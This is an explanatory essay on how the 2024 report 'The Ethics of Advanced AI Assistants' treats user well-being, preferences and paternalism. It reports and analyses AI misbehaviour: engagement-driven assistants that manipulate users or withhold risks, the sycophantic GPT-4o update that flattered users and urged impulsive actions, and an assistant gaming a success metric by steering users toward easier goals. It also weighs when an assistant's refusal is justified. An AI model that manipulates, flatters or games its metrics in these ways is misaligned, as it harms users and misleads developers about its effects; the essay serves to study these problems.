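# User well-being in "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants", the 2024 report led by Iason Gabriel

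## What is the report, and what does it mean by a user's well-being?

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, is a book-length report on the ethical and social questions raised by AI systems that act on people's behalf. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, released it on 19 April 2024. According to *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a profile on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), lead author Iason Gabriel is a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017. He now leads its research on how artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of work, would change the economy, politics and social relations. Gabriel had 56 co-authors. Hendrix (2024), introducing an interview with two of them in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, noted that the group came from several parts of Google, universities including Oxford and Edinburgh,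 and a think tank at Georgetown. In their launch blog post, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) called the report the first systematic treatment of its subject.

Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an AI agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more areas of life, in line with the user's expectations. An agent that plans someone's week, tutors them or keeps them company would count. The definition is deliberately "non-moralised", in that it doesn't guarantee that an assistant is good for anyone, so an agent could meet its user's expectations perfectly and still leave that user worse off. Chapter 6, "Well-being", deals with this possibility. Eight people wrote it, with Nenad Tomašev of DeepMind listed first and Gabriel last.

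Tomašev and the other chapter authors discuss only users, and leave people affected by someone else's assistant to other chapters. They hold that assistants should not harm a user's well-being. They "remain agnostic" about whether developers should aim to raise well-being above a baseline across the board. This position is more cautious than the chapter's tone, since they also see untapped potential in assistants that improve people's physical and mental well-being.

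Tomašev has since gone further in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, because rules against harm set a minimum standard without describing anything better. It compares this to a doctor's job, which includes promoting health as well as preventing disease. Four of the paper's sixteen authors, including Tomašev, had worked on the 2024 report.

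### Three theories and one case

Well-being, in the philosophers' sense, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers who study it want to know what is good for people in itself, rather than merely useful for getting something else, as money is. The chapter describes three answers, and a single example helps to distinguish them.

In her interview with Hendrix, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who also worked on the report, gave the example of an AI companion that brings its user much pleasure and relieves loneliness and anxiety, but isolates the user from other people. Suppose the user is a woman who has just moved to a new city, and she turns down her colleagues' invitations so that she can talk to the companion every evening. Is the companion good for her?

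A hedonist thinks that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Friendships, degrees and lottery wins are good for people only because they add pleasure or take away pain. The companion makes the woman's evenings more pleasant and she worries less, so it is good for her unless it causes enough misery later, for example if the company withdraws it. The friends she has not made matter only if having them would have given her more pleasure or less pain.

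Tomašev and colleagues object to hedonism because other things, such as meaningful accomplishment, also seem to matter for their own sake. They cite Robert Nozick's "experience machine", the classic illustration of this point. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, including those of writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank, but many people feel that a life inside it would lack something. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have well-being of their own, includes the machine among the arguments that favour hedonism's rivals. Tomašev and colleagues also note the complaints that hedonism gives equal weight to all pleasures, even evil ones, and that there is no obvious way to compare pleasures between people. They reasonably discount the comparison problem, because it makes hedonism hard to apply in economics and public policy but doesn't show that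 it is false. That difficulty may still matter to developers, who have to put a theory of well-being into practice.

Desire theorists think that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. *AI Wellbeing* ranks this as perhaps the most popular theory, and it appeals because it gives each person the last word on what makes their own life good. But desire theorists can disagree about whether the companion is good for the woman, because they disagree about which wants count. Revealed preferences are those that an observer infers from behaviour. She opens the app every evening, so by that measure the companion serves her well. Ideal preferences are those she would have if she were fully informed and had time to think clearly. If she could see that in two years she would have nobody in the city to call, she might prefer to have accepted the invitations. Some desire theorists count only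 wants about the overall shape of a life, and if she wants a life with close friends in it, they too will judge the companion bad for her.

The chapter's objection to desire theories is that people sometimes benefit from things they never wanted. A colleague drags the woman to a choir rehearsal and she loves it, though she had never wanted to sing. The objection seems strongest against the revealed-preference version. A defender of ideal preferences can answer that she would have wanted to sing if she had been fully informed.

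On an objective list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The chapter's examples are pleasure, knowledge and deep relationships. The companion gives the woman more pleasure but fewer deep relationships, so a list theorist who puts much weight on relationships will conclude that she is worse off, even if she never misses them. *AI Wellbeing* points out the awkward consequence that something could improve your life while leaving you "utterly cold and uninterested". Tomašev and the other authors ask what belongs on the list, who gets to decide, and whether anyone may set aside a person's preferences because they don't match the list.

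The threefold division is standard but incomplete. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, describes life satisfaction theories as a distinct fourth option, on which well-being consists in a person's own judgement of how their life is going overall. This omission matters a little here because well-being surveys usually measure life satisfaction, among other things. Laukkonen and colleagues add perfectionism, on which a good life consists in developing virtues and exercising human capacities well.

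Perfectionism comes closest to what the report calls flourishing. Chapter 11, on appropriate relationships between users and assistants, defines flourishing as potential for personal growth and development, and distinguishes it from direct benefit. Vallor used her example of a companion to show how the two can differ. Its user benefits every evening but gradually loses the ability to form relationships with people. Chapter 6 uses the word more loosely, and sometimes appears to mean little more than well-being by it.

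### Measuring what nobody can observe

A developer who settled on a theory of well-being would still have to measure it. No instrument detects pleasure, let alone a life going well, so researchers rely on proxies, which are measurable things they expect to rise and fall with well-being. A proxy has high construct validity when it relates closely to the unobservable thing it stands for. Proxies that are easy to measure are often the least valid. According to the chapter, financial welfare is fairly easy to measure but often fails to translate into satisfaction with life.

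The report distinguishes two approaches to well-being. Researchers who take the subjective approach ask people about their own lives. One example is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study involving the chatbot service Character.AI. Participants twice answered six questions, on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and sense of belonging. The researchers reversed the scores for negative feelings and loneliness and averaged all six. The answers were largely consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.88 in the first round and 0.89 in the second.

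Consistency across a whole sample doesn't establish what the average means for one person. The woman with the companion might report better feelings and less loneliness but also less support and a weaker sense of belonging, and her score could stay the same. Whether her life had improved would depend on how much each item should count, and weighting them equally is already a judgment about that.

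Researchers who take the objective approach record things others can observe, such as education, household income or spending. The two approaches are not fully independent, because researchers often derive the objective indicators from what people report about themselves.

Every measure also reflects a conception of well-being. The U-index, which Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger proposed in 2006, measures the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. If the woman is miserable for four of her sixteen waking hours, her index is 25%, and a companion that makes two of those hours pleasant halves it. The practical rationale is that most interventions aim to reduce suffering and few to maximise happiness. Critics reply that a flourishing life requires more than relief from suffering, and the index would not account for the friendships she gave up.

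Well-being is also hard to compare across cultures. People from different groups may give the same answer on a questionnaire when their experiences are quite different, or describe similar experiences differently because they interpret the question or the scale differently. Objective indicators have a similar problem, since some groups care about consumption much more than others do. An assistant that optimised one such measure everywhere would serve some users worse than others.

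Tomašev and colleagues regard the lack of causal knowledge as a major obstacle. Most measures rest on correlations, which can break once somebody acts on them. *Wellbeing Public Policy Needs More Theory* (Fabian, Agarwala and colleagues, 2021) makes the same complaint about government policy, where well-being data contain firm regularities that nobody can yet explain causally. *Living with AI Companions* illustrates the difficulty. It found that sustained use of AI companions predicted less human interaction and, through that, lower well-being. Asking people twice helps to show which came first, but someone whose life was already getting worse might both withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for experiments, in which researchers change something and observe the result.

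A footnote in the chapter shows that a sensible proxy for well-being can be a poor measure of it. It cites a study in which morbidity, the burden of illness, accounted for only 20% of the variance between people in reported well-being, even though health ought to be a strong indicator towards the end of life, since so much else depends on it. The original study, *The role of morbidity for proxy-reported well-being* (Gerlach, Ram and colleagues, 2017), reports less than 20% for all the illness-related factors combined.

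The finding needs some caution because the ratings came from bereaved people looking back on the final year of 1,776 people who had died at ages from 19 to 101, which the footnote doesn't mention. *Linking concurrent self-reports and retrospective proxy reports* (Infurna, Gerstorf and colleagues, 2014) compared ratings of this kind with what 164 people had reported about themselves one to two years before death. The correlation was a moderate 0.42, and the bereaved overestimated life satisfaction by two thirds of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Random error in the ratings would shrink the share of variance that illness could explain, so illness may matter more than the 20% suggests. It could also matter less, if relatives inferred unhappiness from sickness. The study still supports the modest claim that health is an incomplete guide to how a life is going, which is a problem for an assistant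 that would learn about its user from a smartwatch.

### Can the chapter do without a theory?

An obvious objection to the chapter is that it surveys theories of well-being without choosing one. *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* (Hersch, 2020) argues generally against this kind of neutrality. Hersch grants that neutrality appeals to governments because it would let them justify a policy without taking a stand on what a good life is. But every attempt at it fails, in Hersch's view. Some turn out not to be accounts of well-being, some give no useful guidance, and the rest rely on a substantive theory after all. Hersch proposes instead that well-being consists of experiences that a person endorses and that are true to reality. The companion would do badly by that standard if the woman believed that it cared about her.

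The chapter's one firm commitment, that assistants should not do harm, is modest, but it does not escape the argument. Laukkonen and colleagues, who want assistants to do more than avoid harm, concede that people can broadly agree on what counts as success in preventing it. They are probably right about panic and lost sleep, which are bad on any of the theories. But a hedonist will usually deny that the companion harms the woman, and a list theorist will usually insist that it does, so a developer who wants to follow the rule has to take a side.

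Tomašev and colleagues reply, in effect, that developers should openly adopt a view of well-being. Developers must state the assumptions they build on, and they should avoid imposing one universal conception on users whose cultures and circumstances differ. In *Theories of well-being and well-being policy*, Fumagalli similarly advises policy makers to specify which theory of well-being an evaluation relies on.

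This meets part of Hersch's objection, because nobody is pretending to do without a theory of well-being, but it offers little help in choosing a good one. A company could announce that well-being is enjoyment, design its AI companion to produce as much enjoyment as possible, and be fully transparent. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" would presumably call enjoyment a poor proxy. But that judgment requires a theory of what the proxy should track, and the report declines to choose one.

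"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" is less neutral between theories of well-being than it appears. It says that people's preferences may conflict with what will make them flourish, and that an assistant built around desire satisfaction may be easier to direct towards spurious goals than one built around an objective list. A desire theorist would accept either statement only after adding that only ideal preferences count.

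Later writers have mostly taken the same approach while becoming more specific about outcomes. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer an optional mode optimised for long-term well-being, and say that this requires no commitment to a single philosophical doctrine. They name results that engineers can aim for, including less regret, sustained progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. But the list still involves some theory, because accurate beliefs can be unwelcome and unpleasant, and counting them as part of well-being even then assumes an objective-list theory.

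*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a testing platform that draws on several theories. A simulated user holds long conversations with a model, and a judge checks whether particular behaviours occurred. The model passes a negative metric when a harmful behaviour is absent and a positive metric when a desirable behaviour is present, so a developer can assess harm avoidance and active support separately. Because the user is simulated, the scores measure how the model behaves and give only indirect evidence about how people's lives go.

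The chapter closes with six recommendations to developers. They should state a clear, context-dependent conception of well-being, and involve both experts on well-being and the communities that will use the product. They should choose proxies for well-being based on empirical research, and collect both subjective and objective data without violating users' privacy. After release, they should monitor the product's effects using explicit measures that experts helped design. They should also distinguish users' short-term preferences from long-term ones and revealed preferences from ideal ones, and avoid giving too much weight to immediate satisfaction.

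## Why is satisfying users' preferences not enough?

Satisfying people's preferences is usually good for them, so it seems a sensible aim for an assistant, but the report argues that it isn't enough. Its argument builds on an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system. The six often lead to the same action, but not always. Suppose a man with a weak knee tells a fitness assistant to get him running every day.

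| Target | What the assistant does | What that means for the runner |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | It schedules a run every day, even when he has flu |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | It skips days when he is ill, because he meant to get fit |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour suggests he prefers | It adds races against friends, because he never misses one |
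| Informed preferences | What the user would want if he were rational and informed | It cuts the distance, because he would want that if he understood his knee |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for the user | It cuts the distance whether or not he would ever agree |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | It also refuses to spur him on by revealing a friend's weight |

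Informed preferences are what the 2024 report calls ideal preferences.

Few researchers want a system that follows instructions to the letter. Gabriel cites an agent that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles, without ever finishing the race. A system that understood what people meant would avoid such mistakes, but people sometimes intend to do foolish or harmful things. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that preferences, too, can be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

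Revealed preferences still have practical advantages, since an assistant can observe them and respond in real time, and welfare economists have studied them closely. But many different goals can explain the same behaviour, and behaviour reveals little about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies. Gabriel's more basic objection is that it isn't clear why the choices people happen to make should have authority over what an assistant ought to do.

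Gabriel thought well-being was a better target than preferences, partly because people disagree less about well-being than about what it is rational to want. He still found it incomplete, because stealing may be in someone's interest even though it is wrong. He settled on values as the target, in the form of principles that let users direct the system within limits.

### Five things that can be wrong with a preference

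In chapter 5 of the report, Gabriel and Keeling describe an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Chapter 6 adds that they may be inconsistent. Some of these faults are more serious than others for the view that assistants should satisfy preferences.

The runner's preference is underspecified if he wants to "get fit" but has no view on whether that means losing weight or finishing a marathon. The assistant could ask, though he may not have an answer yet. His preference is misinformed if he wants to keep running because he mistakes his knee pain for stiffness. Correct information would fix this, so a defender of ideal preferences can accept the criticism without changing their view.

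Harmful preferences are harder to deal with. Ignorance can lead people to want what hurts them, but Gabriel also mentions addiction, extreme discounting of the future and the wish to hurt oneself. Following David Hume, he notes that a person who is fully informed and reasons well about how to reach a goal could still have a self-destructive one. If the runner understands exactly what he is doing to his knee and still wants to go on, his ideal preference may be the same as his revealed one.

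Adaptive preferences are preferences that people have scaled back to fit their circumstances. Gabriel takes the point from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation. A woman who grew up hearing that sport was not for her might ask a fitness assistant only for a step counter. The assistant could satisfy her completely, and nothing in her behaviour would suggest a problem. To notice one, it would need some idea of what she could reasonably hope for, which it can't learn from her preferences.

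The most common problem is that a user's preferences can conflict. For example, someone may want to train at six in the morning and watch one more episode at midnight. An assistant that serves either wish frustrates the other, so it needs a way to rank them. A desire theorist can say that the assistant should prioritize the wish the person endorses on reflection, but the assistant then has to find out which one that is.

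### How engagement becomes the goal

A company can build an assistant that is bad for people without meaning to. The company makes money when people choose its product and keep using it, so, as Gabriel and Keeling warn, it has an incentive to overoptimise for what users like and neglect what would benefit them. Its engineers also need something to measure, and a change in well-being may take months to show, whereas a click or a thumbs-up arrives within seconds. If they train the assistant on clicks and thumbs-ups, it learns to get more of them.

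Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post to show someone, are the precedent for this problem. Tomašev and colleagues explain that these systems tend to optimise for short-term reward rather than the total value of their recommendations over a longer period. They grant that the two can coincide. A good recommendation may please someone tonight and still seem worthwhile a year later. But apps compete for attention, and a company that gives its users a natural stopping point may lose them to one that doesn't.

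Chapter 9, on influence, applies this to a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement. The assistant might withhold information about the risks of excessive exercise, or play on users' worries about their bodies with a pop-up telling them to keep working out so that they are "date ready". The user keeps exercising and gets injured, but every measure of engagement would have looked good until then.

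The chapter classes this as manipulation because the assistant bypasses the user's judgment. An assistant that explained how exercise helps the heart would be using rational persuasion and might produce just as many workouts, so counting workouts would not distinguish the two. A badly specified objective is enough to cause the manipulation, even if the developer has no malice. In another version of the example, the assistant truthfully tells users that it optimises for their health but omits that it also optimises for engagement. These hypothetical cases show how the harm could come about, but not how common it is.

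An assistant that talks can also please people by agreeing with them. Sycophancy can be an accidental property of the underlying model, but an incentive to keep users happy gives developers less reason to remove it. Chapter 11 connects sycophancy to what Vallor has called "frictionless" relationships. One user of Replika, an AI companion app, explained its appeal by saying that other people come with "baggage, attitude, ego".

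Gabriel and colleagues see two dangers in assistants that always comply. People whom nobody contradicts have little reason to examine their assumptions or ask how they could decide better next time. They may also come to expect the same compliance from other people, and withdraw from those who don't provide it. Gabriel and colleagues worry that companies will build only assistants that serve immediate wants, so that people who want help to grow cannot get it, though they don't argue that everyone should use an assistant for self-improvement. Someone who thinks satisfying preferences is enough could share this worry, since wanting to grow is also a preference.

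### When the assistant changes the user

So far the user's preferences have been treated as fixed. Tomašev and colleagues point out that repeated interaction with the assistant may change them, and that this can make a developer's measure of whether all is well unreliable.

Suppose the developer of the fitness assistant measures how often users reach the goals they set themselves, rather than engagement. Modest goals are easier to reach, so if training rewards the assistant for each success, it may learn to steer people towards them, and the runner who once hoped to finish a marathon becomes content with a walk round the park. The developer could not tell from the score that it rose because he wants less and not because he is fitter, and the runner might sincerely say he is satisfied if asked.

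A footnote in chapter 6 gives a real example of people adapting to a system. Researchers compared a search system with deliberately worsened versions and found that people succeeded in their searches just as often with the worse ones, because they had measurably changed how they searched to make up for the faults. The experiment involved a search tool and changed people's habits rather than their desires, so it supports only the general point that a metric can stay the same while users adapt.

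Preference change is also a problem in principle. If in January the runner wanted to run a marathon, but by June he only wanted to stroll, an assistant that aims to satisfy his preferences needs to know which preference counts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is unclear what alignment with a person's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict across contexts. The runner may have had good reasons to choose an easier goal, and the assistant would need to consider them to judge whether to respect the change.

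### What user ratings reward

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, closely fits the report's argument. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025, a year after the report appeared, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

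OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

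The checks before release then missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the model because users' reactions were positive. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

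This is good evidence that a model can get good ratings even when its own developer considers it bad for people, since the company had strong reasons to prefer another explanation. It is weaker evidence that ratings caused the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effects. The company monitored user feedback, among other things, over the weekend before it withdrew the update, so users may also have helped expose the problem.

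Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the person afterwards.

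Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. A language model rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

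The finding on ratings comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm. Sharma and colleagues then looked at interactions with signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were again above average where users had come to believe something false, but well below average where they had acted against their values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

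The study's most informative finding is that people rated the assistant lower when they could see that it had led them wrong, and higher when they couldn't. Ratings therefore seem to reflect some harms but miss those that depend on the user not noticing, as one would expect if the problem is misinformed preferences. The evidence is observational, though. Only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Some of them may also have wanted to hand over a decision and been right to do so.

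A further experiment suggests that developers can remove some of this bias. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and collected 32 answers to each. They then picked the best answers using a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common, so the model did not reproduce the bias in the raw ratings.

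### Help that leaves people less able

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, an MIT-led study, examined what models do when the quickest help may not be the best. It scored ten models on 809 behaviours using 48,540 simulated conversations, or six per behaviour for each model.

Models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided undesirable ones in 53.1%. Learning and skill development scored lowest on both measures, at 45.9% and 16.3%. Models undermined learning, for example by doing a student's task for them, in about five of every six conversations that tested for it. The ten models differed more in avoiding undesirable behaviours, where the best and worst were 38.6 percentage points apart, than in showing desirable ones, where the gap was 15.9 points.

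One would expect these results from models that satisfy users' immediate requests, since a student who asks for an answer usually wants the answer. But ImpactBench did not test whether training on preferences was the cause. Emotional support was a common strength, which counts against the idea that pleasing users makes models worse at everything that matters to users.

Simulated users also leave out the later results that matter most for learning. A simulated student never sits the exam or discovers a year later that they have forgotten how to write an essay unaided. Nor does the simulation show whether a real person wanted a lesson. A nurse who asks for a spreadsheet formula at the end of a shift may lose nothing by just getting it. Expert reviewers agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they checked, but they were assessing how the models behaved, not how real users were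 affected.

### Better preferences or a different goal?

Defenders of preferences have two good replies to these objections. The first is that satisfying preferences protects choice, because an assistant that gives people what they want is less likely to impose its developer's idea of a good life on them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that giving preferences a role could increase users' agency and autonomy. The second reply is that a thumbs-up is a bad measure of what somebody prefers, because it records a reaction within minutes. A developer could instead ask people a week later whether they were glad they had followed the advice, which would still measure their preferences.

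The Claude ratings give this second reply some support, because people who regretted what they had done already rated those conversations poorly. Asking users again later would probably reveal more regrets. It would help less with people who had come to believe something false, since most of them might still believe it a week later. The developer would have to decide what is true and then ask what these users would prefer if they knew it. That is still a theory about preferences, but it no longer lets users' own judgments decide what is good for them.

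*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes asking about values instead. It criticises Gabriel's 2020 definition of values as too vague to put into practice, and defines them as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that matter only as a means to something else. A developer could then ask the runner what mattered to him when he chose to run, and might learn that it was his friends' company. The assistant could suggest that he and his friends swim together, an option it would not have found from any record of his runs.

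Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that better measurement can rescue preferences as the goal. Part of their argument concerns the formula that AI researchers most often use to infer what people want from what they choose:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the value they can expect from it, by their own standards. β measures how reliably they choose the option with the highest expected value. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing that option.

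Suppose the woman who has moved to a new city spends nine evenings out of ten with her AI companion and one with colleagues. From those 9 to 1 odds, the formula implies that the companion is worth more to her by ln 9, or about 2.2, in units of 1/β. It would give the same figure if she hated the habit and couldn't break it. The formula allows for random errors, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to extensive psychological research showing that human errors are systematic. More data would therefore make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a result showing that behaviour alone cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

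Asking the woman directly would help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they need to choose, and that some values have no common scale. She may care about both comfort and independence, yet there may be no fact about how much of one is worth how much of the other. They therefore want a general-purpose assistant to meet the standards of its role, as we expect a good teacher or doctor to do, and they want everyone with a stake in those standards to negotiate them.

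This position is close to that of the 2024 report, which Matija Franklin also co-wrote. It explains why a good assistant would warn the runner about his knee even if warnings lowered its ratings. But it solves only part of the problem, because the people negotiating the standards will disagree, and their judgments can be as misinformed or adaptive as any user's preferences. It also doesn't resolve the worry about choice unless the agreed standards give each user's own wishes considerable weight. The critique is most convincing against treating preferences as a quantity to maximise. It still allows preferences to limit what an assistant may do to someone, and a person's refusal can deserve respect even when their request is a poor guide to what would help them.

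## Can an assistant serve a user's good without paternalism?

If users' preferences are a poor guide to what is good for them, an assistant could aim at their long-term good instead of their wishes. It would then risk paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices in order to benefit or protect them. Someone would also have to decide what is good for the user, and in practice that would often be the company that built the assistant. In chapter 6, Tomašev and colleagues call the balance between short-term wishes and long-term well-being one of the most important open questions in assistant design.

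Paternalism doesn't have to involve forbidding anything. Gabriel and colleagues mention German motorways where painted lines get closer together near a hazard, which makes drivers feel they are speeding up, so they slow down. The drivers are probably safer, but the lines trigger a reflex rather than giving them a reason to brake. An assistant could do something similar by telling its user that every journey takes ten minutes longer than it does. She would be late less often, but the assistant would be deceiving her for her own good.

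### What the report borrows from medicine

Arianna Manzini and her co-authors on chapter 11 treat autonomy as the capacity for self-governance. An autonomous person acts on their own motives. Medical ethicists use this idea to explain why it is wrong for doctors to decide for their patients. On their standard analysis, consent is valid only if the patient can decide, does so without coercion and knows the relevant facts.

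These conditions are harder to meet with an assistant than with surgery. A child may not be capable of agreeing to a companion that remembers everything, and an adult who has become attached to one may agree to anything to keep it. A surgeon can describe an operation beforehand, but nobody can tell a new user what a general-purpose assistant will be doing for them in three years. Manzini and colleagues point out that people often accept terms of service without reading them, so agreement at sign-up can't cover everything. But asking users again before every decision would exhaust them, and the chapter leaves the right balance to future research.

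A user's consent determines what an assistant may do, but not what kind of relationship with it is good for them. By the chapter's deliberately minimal standard, a relationship is appropriate unless it fails on benefit, flourishing, autonomy or care. Beyond that, users can pursue their own ideals, since they may reasonably disagree about them. For example, one user may want an assistant that nags like a coach, while another may want one that acts as a secretary and never comments. Assistants should likewise support users' personal growth "if so they wish".

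The low bar keeps developers from imposing their ideal of the good life on users. But it offers little guidance about a user who has no wish to grow and is content with an assistant that flatters him.

For individual decisions, Manzini and colleagues suggest the medical model of shared decision-making. The doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes an understanding of her own circumstances, goals and values, and they decide together. An assistant could similarly supply facts and options and take the user's feedback into account. The analogy is limited because a doctor can examine the patient and answers to a profession, while an assistant may know only what its user has typed. Manzini and colleagues also note that an assistant is immune to disappointment, anger and loss of respect, the usual ways people push back when someone oversteps.

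Chapter 6 proposes a more practical approach, in which an assistant generates several plans, each with a different trade-off between the user's goals, and lets the user choose. Tomašev and colleagues think this could greatly empower users, but say that getting AI agents to produce plans that are both good and diverse is an open research problem.

### An illustration: five hours' sleep

Suppose an architect has six weeks until a competition deadline. She normally sleeps eight hours a night, and she asks her assistant for a schedule that allows her five, which would free 126 hours for work. The assistant could comply, offer alternatives, challenge her or refuse.

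Complying treats her as an adult who knows her own life. It is a good response if she understands what she is giving up and thinks the competition is worth it. But she may believe that she will soon get used to five hours of sleep, or that she works as well tired as rested. She would then lack relevant facts, and by the standard of medical consent her request would carry less authority. An assistant that builds the schedule without comment can't learn whether she has those facts.

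Offering alternatives fits the report's safeguards best. The assistant could draw up the schedule she asked for, a second one that cuts her sleep only in the final week, and a third that keeps her eight hours and drops some of the drawings. She would see what she would give up under each plan and still make the decision. However, the way the assistant presents the options can influence her choice. Manzini and colleagues observe that people sometimes accept the default, so if the assistant always preselected the eight-hour plan, she might accept it without the assistant having to argue for it. If it left out the five-hour plan she asked for, it would be refusing her request without telling her.

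The assistant could challenge her by saying that the plan will probably damage both her health and her entry, and asking whether she wants to go ahead. This is rational persuasion, which means influencing someone by giving them reasons. Gabriel and colleagues consider it generally unproblematic because it respects the person's ability to reason. One clear warning leaves the architect better informed and as free as before. Repeating it every evening would give her no new reasons and would start to pressure her.

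Refusal is the hardest response to justify. The user could write the schedule herself in ten minutes, so a refusal would hardly protect her, and it would deprive her of help with the rest of the project. Refusal would be easier to justify if she were an anaesthetist, because the danger to her patients is a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with her own good. It would also be easier to justify if her messages suggested a manic episode, since she might then be incapable of deciding, though the assistant would have to judge that from text and could be wrong.

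The report doesn't say which response is right or, more generally, when an assistant should challenge its user. Manzini and colleagues recognise that an assistant aligned with users' long-term interests may sometimes have to question what they believe and want. Their design questions for researchers include whether to align assistants with those interests or with users' inferred preferences, and whether the answer should vary with age. Chapter 5 adds only that guidance will probably come from users and from principles that society adopts for each kind of use.

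The safeguards still suggest an order. The assistant should first give the architect options and relevant facts, then challenge her if she seems to be missing something important, and refuse only if other people are at risk or she is unable to decide. But this order doesn't account for how much is at stake. A request for two hours' sleep a night would deserve a much firmer answer than a request for six.

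Giving reasons can also wrong someone, according to one argument in chapter 9. Suppose the architect asks whether she should have a child. Philosophers call this a transformative choice, because it would teach her things she can't know beforehand and change what she values. The chapter cites Farbod Akhlaghi, who argues that someone who persuades her may respect her ability to reason and yet violate her "revelatory autonomy", her right to find out who she will become by making the choice herself. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that this could affect what advice assistants may give on such choices, how they should present it and whether they should wait to be asked.

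The argument seems too strong if it rules out ordinary advice. The architect could hear a good case against having a child, have one anyway and still discover who she becomes. Most people would also want a friend to mention the cost of childcare. The worry is more serious for an assistant that argues for one side, because it could push millions of people the same way as they each try to work out what kind of life they want.

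### Helping people when they ask

Manzini and colleagues hope that shared decision-making will produce assistants that benefit users when asked to and in the way users expect. They credit this idea to *Machine Love* (2023) by Joel Lehman, an AI researcher who also co-authored the report.

The formula requires more than satisfying the user's preferences. The architect asked for a five-hour schedule and expects to get one, but the assistant must also benefit her, and her request doesn't make the schedule good for her. On this reading, she controls when and how the assistant pursues her good, while what her good consists in is a separate question. The formula therefore depends on a theory of well-being, and the report leaves open which one.

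Requests can also conflict. Suppose that in January the architect told the assistant to object if she ever planned to work through the night again. If it objects in June, it gives her help she asked for, though not the help she wants now. The formula allows the objection but doesn't settle which request the assistant should follow. A desire theorist who counts only wishes about the overall shape of a life would probably favor the January request.

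People who never ask, such as the woman who had learned to want only a step counter, lose the most under the formula.

Lehman's *Machine Love* treats love as a practical skill of supporting another person's growth, which a machine could exercise without having or faking feelings. Lehman takes four principles from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm: care, responsibility, respect and knowledge. Responsibility, which Fromm understands as being ready to respond, could by itself lead to paternalism, because someone who wants to help may act unasked on their own view of what is best. Respect counterbalances this tendency because it involves wanting other people to grow in their own way. Lehman also wants systems to check with users whether they are having the effect users want, and to let users opt out or, ideally, substitute a model of their own choice.

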